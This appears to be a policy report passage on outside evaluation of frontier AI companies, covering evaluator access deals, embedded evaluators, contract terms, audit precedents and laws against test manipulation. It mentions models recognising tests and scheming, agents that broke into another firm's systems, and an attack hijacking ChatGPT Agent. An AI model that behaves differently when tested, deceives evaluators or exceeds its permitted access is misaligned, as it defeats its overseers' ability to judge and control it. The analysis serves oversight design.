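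The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team became the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), examined GPT-4 before its release. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes the centre's warning that it would have to test and fine-tune the final version itself before anyone could reliably judge the risks of the model OpenAI launched. METR describes its early work with OpenAI and Anthropic as a pilot of informal procedures, for which the companies gave it some non-public access and free computing.

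The government institutes have more formal agreements, but these are voluntary too. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test their models before and after release. In November 2024, the US institute published results from its first joint test with its UK counterpart, AISI. They tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

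Access after release lets the evaluator test what customers use. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI received early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and later attacked the released version. CAISI found two security flaws that at first seemed impossible to exploit. After further analysis, it combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time.

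Evaluators have less time before release, so *UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* suggests doing most of the testing on "proxy" models, which are available earlier and resemble the version that the company will release. How close the resemblance must be is an open scientific question. If the public model later behaves differently from the proxy, the provider has an innocent explanation. AISI also asks companies to guarantee that they won't log its questions. It describes a more sophisticated approach in which evaluators test at intervals, including after major updates or when a company connects new tools to a model.

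Private evaluators can be even more rushed. KPBS's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, an NPR report, says that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days with GPT-6 Astra before release. SecureBio had already reduced the scope of its work, and it received only four days. An independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators. An evaluator with four days can't distinguish special treatment from ordinary drift by repeating its questions over several weeks.

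### Permission to publish

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) prints excerpts from its contracts with outside evaluators. Under one of them, evaluators must submit any planned publication for written approval. OpenAI says it reviews these publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It lists METR's report on GPT-5 and Apollo Research's report on o1, an earlier model, among the work evaluators published after such a review.

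The same excerpt treats a model version's outputs as confidential if that version is still unreleased when the evaluator wants to publish. If a company gave an evaluator an unusually cautious version and then released a different one, the evaluator would need the company's permission to publish the cautious version's answers, which would be its best evidence of the substitution. The clause could therefore hide a substitution even if it was written to protect trade secrets. Companies have ordinary reasons to protect unreleased models, and nothing suggests that OpenAI has used the clause to hide a substitution.

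### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that AI companies should slow down. Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations* quotes the essay's proposal to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". These embedded evaluators would check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess whether its models behave as intended. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

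Six days later, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first partner. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. It also acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings, and no settled way to fund them.

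The terms for METR, which Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October, are more detailed. According to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report published by NDTV, six METR employees have roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld information.

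Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and only METR is in the highest. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a company risk report and needs approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier will receive more information than those in the lowest and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a METR report from the following month, examined how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. The project began before the embedding pledge, and its terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say so, and it published a table of the important evidence it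 could and couldn't discuss.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) summarises the main findings as showing that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier. This was awkward for the company because its chief executive had just called for a slowdown. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but readers still have to trust METR's reading of evidence they can't see.

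### OpenAI's narrower version

OpenAI had tried a form of embedding before Altman's pledge. Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The two researchers could examine internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site and lent them devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose the redactions.

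On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

- Apollo Research will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice. It will publish two reports.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. It can set its own priorities within that run.
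- Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Thezvi welcomes this work but says it does not fulfil Altman's promise. The evaluators have no access to OpenAI's internal chat, the company limits whom they can talk to, and none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI must approve each member of the evaluation team. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright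 infringement.

OpenAI says that the initial assessments focus on models during training and internal use. None of them is designed to establish whether an outside evaluator's account and a customer's account receive the same service, so the endpoint problem is largely outside their scope. Evaluators with a clear, limited task may still find more in four months than a team told to examine everything. OpenAI also calls these agreements a first phase, and says that it and Transluce intend to follow up in early 2027 with an eight-week assessment that would cover more models and examine how test results affect release decisions.

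### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four steps to which each company agreed:

1. Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure they don't hack other systems.
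2. Empower an internal team to check that this monitoring works.
3. Work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses the same controls.
4. Have a committee of independent directors oversee the work and receive reports from the internal team and the outside auditor.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. The signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the Accord's steps into law later.

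Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not create a common, government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method. Each company therefore chooses its own auditor and method. Anthropic mentioned the Accord when it announced METR's access, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its November agreements support its commitments under the Accord.

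The auditor checks whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". This check could miss endpoint manipulation, because a filter that is secretly stricter for an evaluator's account may be doing what the company intended. An auditor who discovered the filter would report it to the directors' committee, but none of the four steps requires anyone to tell the evaluator or the public.

### Why evaluators want to see more than the finished model

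Apollo Research (2026) argues that a model's answers to questions are becoming weaker evidence because models increasingly recognise tests. A model that can deceive people and recognise a test could seem harmless during an evaluation and behave differently afterwards. Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to have deeper access, including to the model's internal workings.

It also wants them to examine how the company trained the model. A developer may say it never rewarded a model in training for scheming (secretly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend), but it can't easily support that claim in public without revealing sensitive details. Apollo Research proposes that an independent body review those details and report only its conclusion. Such a review might also reveal that a company had trained its model to refuse whenever a question resembles a well-known safety benchmark. Neither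 a comparison of accounts nor an attestation can detect that kind of training.

One objection to outside evaluation is that developers understand their own training far better than any outsider could. Apollo concedes this but argues that scheming is a specialised subject, separate from the skills needed to build a product, and that outside experts can spread the cost of studying it over several companies. Apollo says spreading the cost only works if such assessments become normal practice and don't depend on a single cooperative company.

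Even full access doesn't guarantee a useful result. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure useful results now that leading companies have promised to open their operations to evaluators. The investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, in which the company's agents broke into another firm's systems during a test, shows why this is difficult. According to Mother Jones, the three outside researchers had six days on site in total. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. An embedded evaluator that relies on the provider's own model to read the records also has to consider whether someone could have altered that model's answers.

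### What embedding solves and what it makes evaluators depend on

An evaluator outside the company sees only the model's answers, which the provider can alter however it likes. An embedded evaluator can investigate what produced them by reading the rules that route requests, comparing the filters on different accounts, and checking whether the tested weights have the same fingerprint as those serving customers. It can also look for evidence of the decision behind a change, which outsiders most often lack when they find a mismatch.

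An embedded evaluator's chance of finding a relevant change depends heavily on how it searches. Suppose engineers made 3,000 changes to the served system in the month before a test, including one that put a stricter filter on the evaluator's account. Reading 150 changes at random would give the evaluator a 5% chance of finding the filter. Searching for the account's name would find it immediately, unless the filter applied to a group of accounts with an innocuous label.

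A better check would be to send the same questions from the declared account and from an ordinary one, then trace both sets through the company's records. This requires no customer data, so it would fit the restrictions on METR at Anthropic. But METR's access matches that of Anthropic's risk-assessment teams, so METR could run this check only if those teams can see how the company handles live traffic.

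An embedded evaluator depends on the company's records, staff and continued permission instead of on its answers. If the evaluator uses company devices, the company can record which files it opens and may learn what it is looking for. Someone who wanted to hide a manipulation could see that the evaluator had started reading about account filters and remove the rule before the evaluator got to it. Logs that nobody can alter unnoticed would make this harder, but the evaluator would need to know that the logs were complete.

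The evaluator also depends on employees being willing to talk. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed criticised the November terms. OpenAI said it dismissed them for some form of inappropriate information sharing during an outside safety collaboration. Thezvi argues that, whether or not the dismissals were justified, they could discourage others from speaking openly. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, recalled that in the week he left, he saw outside evaluators negotiating for small improvements in access, even though Altman had already promised much more.

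Evaluators also have an interest in staying on good terms with AI companies. METR wrote in one of its reports that free use of companies' products and access to unreleased models incentivize "a cordial relationship". NPR reports that METR also disclosed that some of the people working on that evaluation had close personal relationships with AI company staff, and that it shared a research centre with employees of AI laboratories. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* names David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, among those who doubt METR's independence because it has links to people who work for Anthropic or invest in it. METR responds that neither AI companies nor their executives fund it.

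Accenture has a more direct financial interest. Anthropic pays for its evaluation work, though Anthropic thinks pooled or government money should eventually replace these payments. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic already had a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. More than 100 AI researchers signed a letter saying that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they examine, a condition Accenture clearly does not meet. Goodfire's position is also awkward because, according to a report cited by Thezvi, OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined.

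Excluding everyone with a connection to the company would leave few qualified evaluators. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that experts have probably crossed paths professionally with the people they assess. Disclosing these connections helps readers judge a favourable report, but an evaluator that wants to be invited back still has a reason to soften its criticism.

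Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The comparison fits the daily access better than the balance of power, because a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic selected METR and offered the access voluntarily.

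### What a written assurance adds

When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it used an "assurance checklist" to ask OpenAI about matters that affected how far METR could trust its results. OpenAI reviewed the report before publication. METR's Lucas Sato later said that the redactions included further details and the specific wording of the checklist, and that none of them affected METR's conclusions or tone. Without the exact wording, outsiders can't judge how much OpenAI committed to.

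METR also used company statements in its review of a 2025 risk report from Anthropic. It received internal documents and written replies to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. METR tried to mark the conclusions that depended on this non-public evidence, so that readers could distinguish what it had tested from what Anthropic had told it.

Under OpenAI's agreement with Apollo, Apollo can't publish something it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI can therefore keep out of the report any employee's remark that Apollo can't establish independently, but Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm a statement and explain how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions.

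A company willing to manipulate a test might also lie about it, so its assurance is not independent evidence. But an assurance makes a lie easier to prove and more damaging if exposed. Suppose a company states in writing that it gave the evaluator's account no special filters, instructions or routing. If the evaluator later finds a special filter, the company can no longer call it a routine measure without explaining why its statement was false. Staff who prepare the statement also have to ask colleagues whether it is true, which may uncover an honest mistake or bring more people into a dishonest scheme.

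In the earlier example, the evaluator had a 50% chance of spotting a discrepancy and a 20% chance of then showing that it was deliberate, and there was a 20% chance that anyone would act on that, so the chance of exposure was 2%. If a precise assurance raised the chance of showing intent to 60% and the chance of action to 50%, the chance of exposure would be 15%. The penalty needed to deter manipulation worth $50 million would fall from $2.5 billion to about $333 million. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an assurance works best alongside a real check, because if the evaluator has no chance of spotting a discrepancy, the chance of exposure is zero whatever the company signs.

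### A company can take back a pledge

Anthropic has changed its safety promises before. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, the company promised to define each safety level before reaching the one below it. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under level 3 protections without publishing everything it had promised about level 4. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that the current policy included capability thresholds for level 4.

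In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped a more important promise, to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, which could make the world less safe. The new policy relies more on published risk reports and outside review, and METR has since carried out some of that review.

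The argument for the change is reasonable, and Anthropic made it openly. But a company could give much the same reason for ending an evaluator's access. It could say, for example, that its rivals give no outside evaluators access and might learn its secrets from a published report. An evaluator relying only on a voluntary pledge could criticise that decision but would have no right to keep its access.

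## Terms and powers that would make a promise binding

A contract can give an evaluator rights that a voluntary pledge doesn't, and a law can bind a company that never agreed to a contract. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI developers currently control the terms of outside evaluations, both when they invite an evaluator and when they pay one. An evaluator has the most bargaining power before testing starts, while the company still wants the result.

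### Eight terms to ask for

| Term | Manipulation it addresses |
|---|---|
| A recorded identifier for the whole served system, before, during and after the test | Changing the weights, filters, hidden instructions or routing under the same model name |
| No different treatment of test traffic, except differences the provider describes beforehand | Giving the evaluator's account a stricter filter, more computation or another version |
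| No viewing, keeping or training on the questions without consent | Blocking those exact questions, or teaching the model the answers |
| Notice of every change that could affect the answers | Passing off a deliberate change as a routine update |
| Unannounced retests after release, through ordinary accounts | Going back to the old system when the test ends |
| Preserved logs of requests and of changes to the system | Deleting the evidence, or calling a deliberate change a mistake |
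| Freedom to publish, with a short list of permitted redactions | Burying a finding of manipulation |
| A stated penalty, which an independent arbitrator applies | Accepting a week of bad press as the price of a good result |

The identifier should be a list of fingerprints, one each for the weights, hidden instructions, filters, routing rules, sampling settings and tools. A single fingerprint would change with every small update without showing which part had changed. The list must also cover rules for individual accounts, because the provider could apply a stricter filter to one account without changing the general settings. Kalkar and colleagues would similarly limit each finding to a particular version, including its components, external tools and controls, and require a new review when the developer deploys an updated model. The provider's own software calculates the fingerprints, so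 without hardware attestation they are only the provider's claim, though a false fingerprint is harder to explain away than a vague version name.

The ban on different treatment needs exceptions. Evaluators sometimes want a version without filters, and a provider may have good reason to restrict anyone who asks about pathogens. If the contract allows any difference the provider describes in writing before the test, only undisclosed differences are breaches.

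A provider's software has to read the questions to answer them, but the provider can promise to use automated processing only for that and to protect the service. It would need the evaluator's consent before letting staff read the questions, training on them or adjusting filters to them. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, already forbids companies to train on any part of its evaluations. It also withholds the solutions to its private tests and reports only overall scores, so that developers can't pick out particular tasks to work on. SecureBio keeps a further set of tasks private and regularly checks whether models do worse on those than on the rest.

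Preserving full logs conflicts with keeping the questions from the provider, because the logs would contain them. The provider can instead store the time, account, settings and a fingerprint of each question and answer, while the evaluator keeps the text. If they later disagree about what the model said, the evaluator can produce the text and anyone can check it against the fingerprint. When the served system changes, the log should record what changed, when, who approved it and which accounts it affected.

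An evaluator that asks for legal protection for a covert test reveals itself. Agreeing to retests in advance avoids this, because the provider can permit a year of tests from ordinary accounts without learning which accounts or which days. The evaluator could leave a sealed list of the accounts with a lawyer, so that a criminal whose account the provider had closed couldn't claim to be the evaluator.

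If the contract makes the company pay for breaking its promise, courts in the United States and England may refuse to enforce a payment that is out of proportion to the interest it protects. An evaluator that received the money would have a financial reason to accuse the company. The contract could instead require the company to pay a moderate sum to a third party, and let the evaluator withdraw its verdict and publish the reason.

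### A ban that hardware companies already accept

MLPerf is a set of benchmarks that measure how fast computers train and run AI models. Chip and server makers submit results, and they want high scores as much as AI developers do. Under MLPerf's rules for running models, a system "should not detect and behave differently for benchmarks". Submitters also may not build any information about the content of the test data into their software, and results that nobody can replicate are invalid.

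Jiang (2022), in *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines*, explains how an auditor can enforce these rules. The auditor signs a non-disclosure agreement and gets remote access to the submitter's machine, or at least watches its screen and tells staff which commands to run. The auditor compares the hardware and software with the description in the submission and reruns some of the benchmarks, which it may choose at random. By convention, a 2% difference in speed counts as material. If the software differs from the submitted version, the submitter must explain the difference in writing to the auditor and MLCommons, the consortium that runs MLPerf.

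In one check for answers stored in advance, the auditor asks the company to damage the model slightly, for example by removing a layer, and rerun the test. A system that uses the model to produce its answers should now give bad ones at about the same speed. If the answers stay good, they didn't come from the model. An evaluator with similar access to an AI provider could ask it to add a harmless but conspicuous hidden instruction to the system that customers use. If the evaluator's answers didn't change, its requests would be going to a different system.

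EEMBC, an industry group that benchmarks small processors, requires a publicly available device with typical power use, such as the median of a large sample, so that companies can't submit an unusually good chip. An AI evaluator can ask for the settings of a typical paying account for the same reason.

MLPerf is a limited precedent because its auditors measure speed, can inspect the machine and have a target for accuracy, whereas nobody knows in advance how often a new chatbot should refuse. But MLCommons has moved closer to the endpoint problem with MLPerf Endpoints, which measures the performance of AI services through their network interface. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* describes the first demonstration version, released on 19 March 2026. AMD, Intel, Google and Nvidia were among the first to submit results. MLCommons (2026) planned to accept results continuously instead of twice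 a year, while keeping peer review and audits. Some large technology companies therefore already accept that others may check their results, at least for speed, before anyone relies on them.

### What auditors and evaluators ask for themselves

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for outside scrutiny of AI companies. It calls for auditors to verify companies' safety and security claims using secure access to non-public information. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit from more demand for audits.

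The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can mainly describe one system. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, which matches the best current practice, as a starting point for all frontier AI. AAL-2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

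By these definitions, the eight terms can't raise an endpoint evaluation to AAL-4, because a provider that writes its own logs can leave something out. They would move it toward AAL-2 by replacing some of the provider's assurances with records an outsider can check.

Brundage and colleagues also propose that every finding state the conditions it depends on and lapse automatically when a key condition no longer holds. They want automated monitoring of the endpoint's behaviour and settings, plus new reviews after major releases and serious incidents. The identifier makes automatic expiry workable, because a finding could lapse when the fingerprint of the weights or filters changes but remain valid after an update to the billing software.

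The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluators, sets out minimum conditions in its AEF-1 standard. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises them. Evaluators need to be able to ask open-ended questions and, ideally, to examine the model's internal workings. They also need enough time, enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and control over the evaluation's scope and methods and how the results are presented.

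The eight terms don't guarantee any computing power or time, so an evaluator should also ask for the AEF-1 conditions. Those conditions alone don't prevent endpoint manipulation, because an evaluator could have unlimited questions, twenty working days and complete freedom to publish, and still be testing a version that nobody else receives. SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, reduces this risk by requesting a version as close as possible to the planned product, including its tools, reasoning settings and safeguards, and then reporting which configurations it had access to.

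Research by Adan and colleagues suggests that control over the questions isn't enough. They studied twelve African AI evaluation projects and three international joint tests, and recorded who designed each evaluation and who controlled the computers, funding and model access. Participants who controlled only the design never had more than partial independence. This result follows partly from the study's definition, which counts an evaluator as independent only if it can keep testing without a supplier's approval. But that definition suits endpoint testing, because a provider can withdraw free access after an unfavourable report. The contract should therefore guarantee access for the retest period, whatever the first result.

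### A two-week test, and a filter that lasts as long

Suppose a provider agrees to a test of a model that is already on sale. On day 1, it puts a stricter filter on the evaluator's account, and on day 15 it removes the filter. The model fulfils 8% of harmful requests for ordinary users, but the evaluator sends 500 such requests during the test and the model fulfils only 10 of them, or 2%. If the provider kept complete records, they would look like this:

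| Record | Day before the test | Days 1–14 | From day 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the filter rules | A | B | A |
| Harmful requests fulfilled, ordinary accounts | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Harmful requests fulfilled, evaluator's account | 8% | 2% | 8% |
| Log of changes | No special rule | Rule added for one account | Rule removed |

The identifier exposes the change only if the evaluator has a fingerprint from outside the two weeks. Readings on days 1, 7 and 14 would all be B and look stable. The evaluator therefore needs a reading from before the provider knows the start date, and another later.

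A retest through an ordinary account doesn't depend on the provider's records. On day 40, the evaluator sends 500 new requests of the same kind, and the model fulfils 40 of them. If the system hadn't changed, the chance of a difference this large between the two tests would be less than one in 10,000. But the provider can say that it updated the model after the first test.

If the provider reported no update, it cannot blame one without admitting that it broke the notice term. Otherwise, it must accept that the evaluator's account had a different system. It could still blame a configuration error. The log can settle that question if it records that someone added the rule to a single account on the first day of the test and removed it just after the last day, because an innocent error is unlikely to begin and end with the test.

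The provider must keep log entries until after the retest. If it deletes them after 30 days, the entry for adding the rule disappears on day 31, before the retest, and only the entry for removing it remains. Keeping entries for a year would preserve both. So that the evaluator can detect later edits, the provider could send it a fingerprint of the whole log every evening. The fingerprint wouldn't reveal the log's contents, but it would no longer match if anyone rewrote the entry for day 1. The fingerprint doesn't help if the provider never recorded the rule.

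The other terms don't reveal the filter. The ban on different treatment makes using the filter a breach, freedom to publish lets the evaluator tell customers about it, and the penalty gives the provider a reason not to use it. The limits on using the questions do little against the filter, because the provider can restrict an account without reading what it sends.

These terms raise the chance of exposure in the honesty condition. Suppose the retest has a 90% chance of detecting the difference, the logs have an 80% chance of showing that it was deliberate, and there is a 90% chance that the evaluator publishes and the penalty follows. The combined chance is about 65%, so a penalty of about $77 million would deter a manipulation worth $50 million. If the chance of showing intent were only 20% without the logs, the penalty would have to be about $309 million. These probabilities are invented,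 but they illustrate how much deterrence can depend on evidence of intent.

The records matter even more when the change is smaller. If the model fulfils 3% of harmful requests for ordinary users and 2% for the evaluator, two tests of 500 questions each will usually miss the difference. The evaluator would need about 3,800 questions in each test for an 80% chance of detecting it. The filter changes the fingerprint and adds an entry to the log however few answers it affects.

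If the model is tested before release, a retest after launch can show that the product behaves differently from the tested version, but the evaluator has to rely mainly on the logs to find out why.

### Objections from providers

Security is the most serious objection. A full list of filters and routing rules would help attackers, who could deceive or bribe any outsider with access to it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists precautions for evaluators working inside a company, including company-managed devices, vetting, escorts and logs of what they open. Most of the eight terms require less access than that. The fingerprints disclose no settings, and the evaluator needs only the log entries that could affect its own account and the comparison accounts. If it finds something suspicious, it can inspect the relevant rule at the company's office. But *Embedded Assessments for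 Frontier AI* also warns that too much company control over an evaluator's access, notes or records could undermine the evaluator's independence.

Companies also want to protect trade secrets and users' privacy. This concern has a real basis: Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that people have used even ordinary endpoint access to copy models' abilities and extract training data. An evaluator can check its own account without seeing customers' conversations, and MLPerf's auditors already work under non-disclosure agreements. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site. The contract can let the company check a draft for factual errors and confidential details without giving it a veto. SecureBio lets developers request redactions to protect confidential business information but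 not to hide unfavourable results, and it tells readers whether a redaction materially affects its conclusions.

A company might offer more questions or computing power in place of internal access. Goyal and colleagues tested this trade by training small neural networks to act as auditors. Extra data and computing power mattered more than access to the model's internals when the auditor had to estimate whether a model treated two groups differently. But access to the internals was decisive when the auditor had to detect that a developer had reported the model's answer to a different input, and the layers nearest the input helped most. That experiment used 1,500 small classifiers, so the result may not carry over to large language models. Still, it suggests that a provider can't settle doubts about manipulation by offering more questions.

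OpenAI kept most of the control over the outside investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. According to Goyal and colleagues, the three researchers could investigate only seven questions agreed beforehand, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact any non-public information.

Cost is a weaker objection. If engineers make 3,000 changes a month and each record takes 10 kilobytes, a year's log is about 360 megabytes. Staff time costs more, because someone has to build the fingerprinting system, answer the evaluator's questions and review drafts. Large companies can afford that more easily than small ones, so it makes sense to require the full set of terms only for tests with serious consequences. Tech Policy Press published a proposal for leading AI companies to pay for assessments through a common fund, which would also make evaluators less dependent on any one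 company. The Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry group, would convene the fund's founding members and provide the initial money.

Providers can reasonably object to a freeze on updates, since they may need to fix a dangerous flaw during a test. The contract can allow urgent fixes if the provider gives notice within a day, records a new identifier and keeps the old version available to the evaluator where that is safe. If the old version is not kept available, the evaluator has to report the two versions separately, which makes the results less precise. With a true rate of 5%, the margin of error is about 1.9 percentage points for 500 questions but about 3 for only the first 200. The provider could pay for repeating those 200 questions on the new version.

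A provider may also refuse. Frontier Model Forum (2025) supports third-party assessments "where appropriate", as a complement to companies' internal assessments, which leaves companies to decide when outside assessment is appropriate. An evaluator that insists on strict terms may lose the work to a more accommodating one. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose standard terms, so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor. They also want governments to require audits when buying AI systems, so a developer that refused an audit would risk losing a defence contract.

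### What the law can compel

| Law | What it does | Does it reach a system altered for the test? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 92 and 101 | Lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and fine their providers | Partly. It has no express ban, but the Commission can fine a provider for misleading information or for withholding access |
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028 | Only indirectly, if the auditor looks for it. The main duty is to have an audit |
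| California AB 1405 | Requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029 | No. The duty falls on auditors |
| California SB 813 | Lets the state designate qualified verification organisations | No. Developers don't have to use one |

The EU has the strongest of these powers. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the provider is complying, if the documents it has requested don't show this, or to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts to test the model and demand access through an endpoint or by other technical means, including access to source code. If the Office asked only for an endpoint, it would have the same problem as any other evaluator. Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, argues that access to weights and infrastructure is particularly important because endpoint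 tests alone can't identify some systemic risks.

Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. If the maximum fine were the provider's only loss, it would deter a manipulation worth €50 million only when the chance of exposure was at least 8.3%. Deterrence under the law therefore depends on good detection as much as it does under a contract.

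Under Article 91, the Commission could require the provider to state in writing whether the account used for the evaluation receives the same weights, filters, instructions and routing as a customer's. A false answer would be punishable under Article 101, even though the Act doesn't expressly ban test detection. The Commission might also argue that a provider that served evaluators a special version had failed to give them access to the model, but that interpretation is untested.

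Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must keep detailed records of their safety and risk management for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. These records could show why a company made a change, but they may not include the routine server settings that would show when, so the Commission should ask for those separately.

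According to Kalkar and colleagues, the Illinois law requires qualified professionals to audit large developers' assessments of catastrophic risk. An auditor might find a special filter by examining the company's records, but probably not by examining only its risk documents. A provider can also prepare for an annual audit. The proposed federal FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would require assessments every six months, which would shorten the gaps but leave the timing predictable.

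California's two laws may improve the supply of competent evaluators without creating demand for them. SB 813 requires verification organisations to demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods to obtain their designation by 2028. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but Goyal and colleagues explain that the definition is narrow, covering death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. A secret filter that inflated a test result would not by itself count as such an incident.

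American law is stricter about cars. The Clean Air Act forbids companies to make, sell or install defeat devices, so regulators can punish a scheme like Volkswagen's without first showing that the company answered a question falsely. A legislature could create a similar offence for AI by banning providers from secretly changing a served system because of an evaluation. It could also require them to keep the logs needed to prove such a change.
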